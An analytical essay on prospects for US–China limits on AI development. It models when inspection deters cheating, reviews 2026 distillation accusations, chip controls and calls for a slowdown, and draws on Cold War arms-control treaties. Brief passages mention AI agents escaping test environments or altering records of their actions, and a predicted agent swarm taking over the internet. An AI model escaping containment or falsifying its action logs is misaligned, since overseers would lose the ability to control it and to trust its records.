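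Unequal positions make it hard to find a fair limit on computing power. In 2025, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the largest clusters and China had 15%. If both countries halved their computing power, the United States would keep its five-to-one lead and China would have agreed to stay behind. If each country were instead capped at 10% of the 2025 total, the United States would have to give up computing power equal to 65% of that total, and China only 5%.

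Private companies run the AI systems that an agreement between governments would cover. A government could therefore blame a violation on a company, and its rival would struggle to tell whether this was true. Manoj Harjani, the Singapore researcher who doubted that the two countries would use an alert system effectively, told The Straits Times that companies on both sides will keep pressing for an advantage. Barnett also expects companies to lobby against restraint. He cites an AI-generated news site, apparently funded by an AI company, that was intended to discredit the company's critics.

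A country that breaks an agreement by publishing a model's weights cannot take them back, whereas a country that builds too many missiles can dismantle them. One such release would also defeat the purpose of every other country's restraint.

### A two-state example

Suppose two states agree to hold back. If both keep the agreement, each gets a benefit of 3. A state that secretly races while the other holds back gets 4 if nobody detects it. If somebody does, it gets only 1, because it faces sanctions and a rival that has started racing again. With *p* as the chance of detection, secret racing pays on average

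4(1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 4 − 3*p*

Restraint is at least as good when 4 − 3*p* is no more than 3, so *p* must be at least one third. If the prize for going undetected is 10 instead of 4, the average is 10 − 9*p*, and *p* must be at least seven ninths, or about 78%. If the prize is 100, *p* must be at least about 98%.

People who agree about how reliably inspectors can detect cheating may still disagree about whether a treaty would hold, because they differ on how much a state could gain by cheating. Someone who expects AI to give the leader a useful but modest advantage can accept fairly weak inspection, while someone who expects superintelligence needs inspectors who almost never fail. This is awkward for supporters of a strict treaty, because the more powerful AI becomes, the more reason there is to restrict it and the more tempting it is to cheat.

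The example leaves out several things that would make restraint harder. The table adds them one at a time.

| Assumption | Detection needed if the prize is 4 | Detection needed if the prize is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 33% | 78% |
| Error: inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state one time in ten | 40% | 80% |
| Mistrust: each state sees a 20% chance that the other is already cheating | 42% | 81% |
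| Weak punishment: a state caught cheating still gets 2 | 50% | 88% |
| Unequal costs: a state that is behind gets only 2 from mutual restraint | 67% | 89% |

The row on error assumes that a wrongly accused state gets 1, as if it had cheated. The row on mistrust assumes that an honest state gets 0 if its rival cheats, and that each state gets 1 if both race. With a prize of 4, a state that thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be cheating will race, however good the inspectors are.

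A longer secret project gives inspectors more chances to find it. If the project takes three years and inspectors have a 20% chance of finding it each year, their overall chance is 49%. That is enough to protect an agreement when the prize is 4, but not when it is 10. This conclusion assumes that finding the project in the third year is as useful as finding it in the first, which is doubtful if the cheater has almost finished.

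Leaders' fear of AI can also help sustain an agreement. Suppose they think a secret project has a one-in-four chance of ending in a disaster worth 0. A prize of 4 is then worth only 3 on average, the same as restraint, so racing is no better even if nobody could detect the project. For a prize of 10, the chance of disaster would have to be 70% to make the two equal. Evidence that persuaded both governments of the danger might therefore help an agreement as much as better inspection.

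### Accusations and chip controls

On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a rival's outputs. The agencies allege in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that the companies sent millions of requests to American models, often through resellers that hid who was asking, and that the Chinese government probably knew. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said many AI companies use distillation, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

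The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, so the dispute is about how the companies obtained access and on what scale. At least one detail in the advisory is unclear. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek could have used it for a later version of V3. Still, governments need to get such details right if they want others to believe their accusations.

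If the accusation is correct, it weakens the common argument that Chinese companies would overtake American ones if the United States slowed down. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. But the agencies describe distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, and a company that relies so heavily on copying American models would find it harder to overtake them than to follow them.

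On 15 November the US Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), announced tighter controls on chips. The new rule covers companies that rent advanced chips in other countries because they cannot import them. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

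The US rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same day. The Treasury, whose secretary leads the American side of the AI dialogue with China, wrote the rule with the National Security Council. The summit was still friendly, though The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the disputes over chips and export controls remain open. This is modest evidence that talks about AI can continue despite a dispute over chips.

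Chip controls could make a later agreement harder to verify. Reuters reports that Bessent told CNBC China had ordered few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy under licence because it was trying to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, inspectors will have to track chips from more factories, including some in China, which has little reason to welcome American inspectors.

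### Calls to pace development together

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September arguing that AI companies should slow down enough for safety measures to keep up. He predicted that without a slowdown, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet in six to 12 months. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* lists his three main proposals: independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among the leading developers, and more international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported his call.

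Some of the companies' senior staff have also supported limits, including Chan's co-authors at OpenAI and Anthropic, who want governments to consider capping the pace of AI progress. But American competition law generally forbids competing companies from agreeing to produce less, so they would probably need the government's permission to slow down together. Trump has shown no interest in giving it. He called the demands for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, WYSO reports.

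Amodei wrote in an essay that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips and chip-making equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for containing China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to the computing power needed for advanced AI.

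A larger American lead might give American companies more time to be careful, as Amodei could argue, but it gives China no reason to agree. Neither government currently supports slowing down, and each suspects that a slowdown would mainly benefit the other.

Chinese officials take some of the dangers seriously. Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, warned in September that certain countries' AI could now find software flaws on a large scale and carry out complex hacking, putting China's infrastructure at risk. He had American companies' models in mind. American officials say much the same about Chinese models. Both governments could respond to this shared fear by agreeing on rules about hacking or by building better hacking tools.

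China has also made safety commitments. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary promises to test their models for dangers and set up safety teams. A national framework published in September 2025 lists loss of human control among the risks of AI. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in writing. China could keep all these commitments without slowing its companies down, so the commitments are better evidence that it would discuss risks than that it would accept limits.

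### What happened to earlier agreements

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the UN with a plan for controlling atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage all atomic work that could contribute to a bomb, and would license and inspect the rest. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

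The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, refused to give up its veto, and feared that foreign inspectors would be spies. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The plan failed partly because the country that was behind would have had to stop while its rival still had the weapon. Lee's question about chips raises the same difficulty. A fairer plan might have failed too, since Stalin had already ordered his scientists to build a bomb as fast as they could.

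The Soviet Union agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned the development, production and possession of biological weapons but included no inspections. Although it was one of the treaty's three official custodians, it soon expanded its biological weapons programme to tens of thousands of workers. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia admitted to it in 1992.

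The Soviet programme was hard to detect because laboratories can use much of the same equipment for vaccines and for weapons. Soviet leaders also appear to have believed that the United States was cheating, even though President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. In terms of the two-state example, the chance of detection was low and mistrust was high. The case shows that large secret projects do not always leak soon. It is particularly relevant to AI because data centres can also use the same equipment for permitted and forbidden work.

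In the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain promised not to test nuclear weapons in the air, in space or under water, and none of them has done so since. They had first tried to ban all tests, but underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes without visiting the site. American negotiators wanted at least seven inspections a year, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would allow no more than three because he suspected the inspectors would spy. The three countries therefore left out underground tests and banned only those that others could detect from far away.

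Cheating also offered little reward, because each country could keep improving its weapons underground. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did not stop the arms race. An AI agreement modeled on this treaty would probably last but might fail to restrict the most dangerous work.

### Partial routes

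A few states could begin an agreement without the others. France and China refused to sign the test ban treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980, but the treaty survived. Countries that stay out would be a bigger problem for an AI agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They expect the two countries to have enough influence to bring in nearly everyone else before then. Barnett thinks this will become harder if AI development spreads to more countries or if fewer states side clearly with either power.

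A narrow agreement could follow the test ban and cover only what outsiders can see. For instance, the United States and China could promise that their companies would not publish the weights of any model that fails an agreed test of whether it helps with biological weapons. Anyone could check whether a company had published a model, and independent testers could download it and run the test. China would give up more, because it presents itself as a leader in open-source AI. The United States might have to offer something in return, such as easier access to chips for medical research.

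Experts disagree about whether the American lead in AI helps cooperation. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence in the lead makes him more willing to talk, though Chan considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reports. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the lead is small enough for China to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He thought the September summit may already have achieved almost as much as the relationship allows, according to VOA. Both views favour small agreements over a comprehensive treaty.

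Technical exchange between scientists is easier to start. In September 1962, at one of the Pugwash conferences on the dangers of nuclear weapons, Soviet and American scientists proposed sealed instruments that could record earthquakes and underground explosions without foreign staff. Khrushchev accepted the idea in principle that December. The governments still could not agree on inspections, but the scientists had reduced the number of questions in dispute.

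AI scientists from China and the West have held similar meetings since 2023. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University says the "low-hanging fruit" is a conversation about how each country sees the risks. As was true at Pugwash, the people who know most about the newest systems are often not allowed to discuss them. Many of these AI experts work for companies, so governments would need to persuade the companies to let them attend.

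Governments could also share safety findings without sharing capabilities. In 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, gave a public speech about the locks that stopped American crews from arming a nuclear weapon without permission. He did so partly to encourage the Soviet Union to take similar precautions. Such a lock makes an accidental war less likely without making the bomb more powerful. For AI, the equivalent might be a way to stop agents from leaving a test environment or altering records of their actions.

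Other findings are harder to share safely. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI follow people's intentions, and it later helped turn language models into useful commercial chatbots. A description of a safeguard can also show attackers how to get around it. Officials could start with findings that would help a rival control its models without making them more capable, and have technical staff check each one before release.

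Barnett suggests that governments tell each other where large data centres are and how capable their unreleased systems have become. Knowing each other's capabilities would help both countries decide when to hold back together, but a government that learned it was further behind than it thought might speed up.

### What would change people's minds

A sceptic should pay most attention to actions that a government has reason to avoid, and little to more friendly summits. If either country used the incident channel to report an accident that the other had not yet noticed, that would be strong evidence of cooperation. So would a joint test of the same model in which both governments published a result that embarrassed one of them.

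Events will soon test whether technical talks on AI between the United States and China can survive worse relations. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and comments on the chip rule close on 19 January. If the talks continued even after the truce collapsed or the United States tightened the rule again, sceptics would have to admit that the talks did not depend on good relations. If either government cancelled the talks in retaliation, optimists would have reason to expect less of anything more ambitious.

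An optimist should also reconsider if a government hid a serious incident that later became public, or if investigators found a large training project that had run in secret for years. Finding such a project would suggest that the chance of detection is closer to that under the Biological Weapons Convention than under the test ban.

Both countries should watch how much advantage a lead in AI gives. If rivals keep catching up within months and the leader gains little in the meantime, countries have little to gain by cheating, and even imperfect inspection might deter them. But if AI speeds up research so much that a six-month lead becomes decisive, the same inspection would no longer deter either country.
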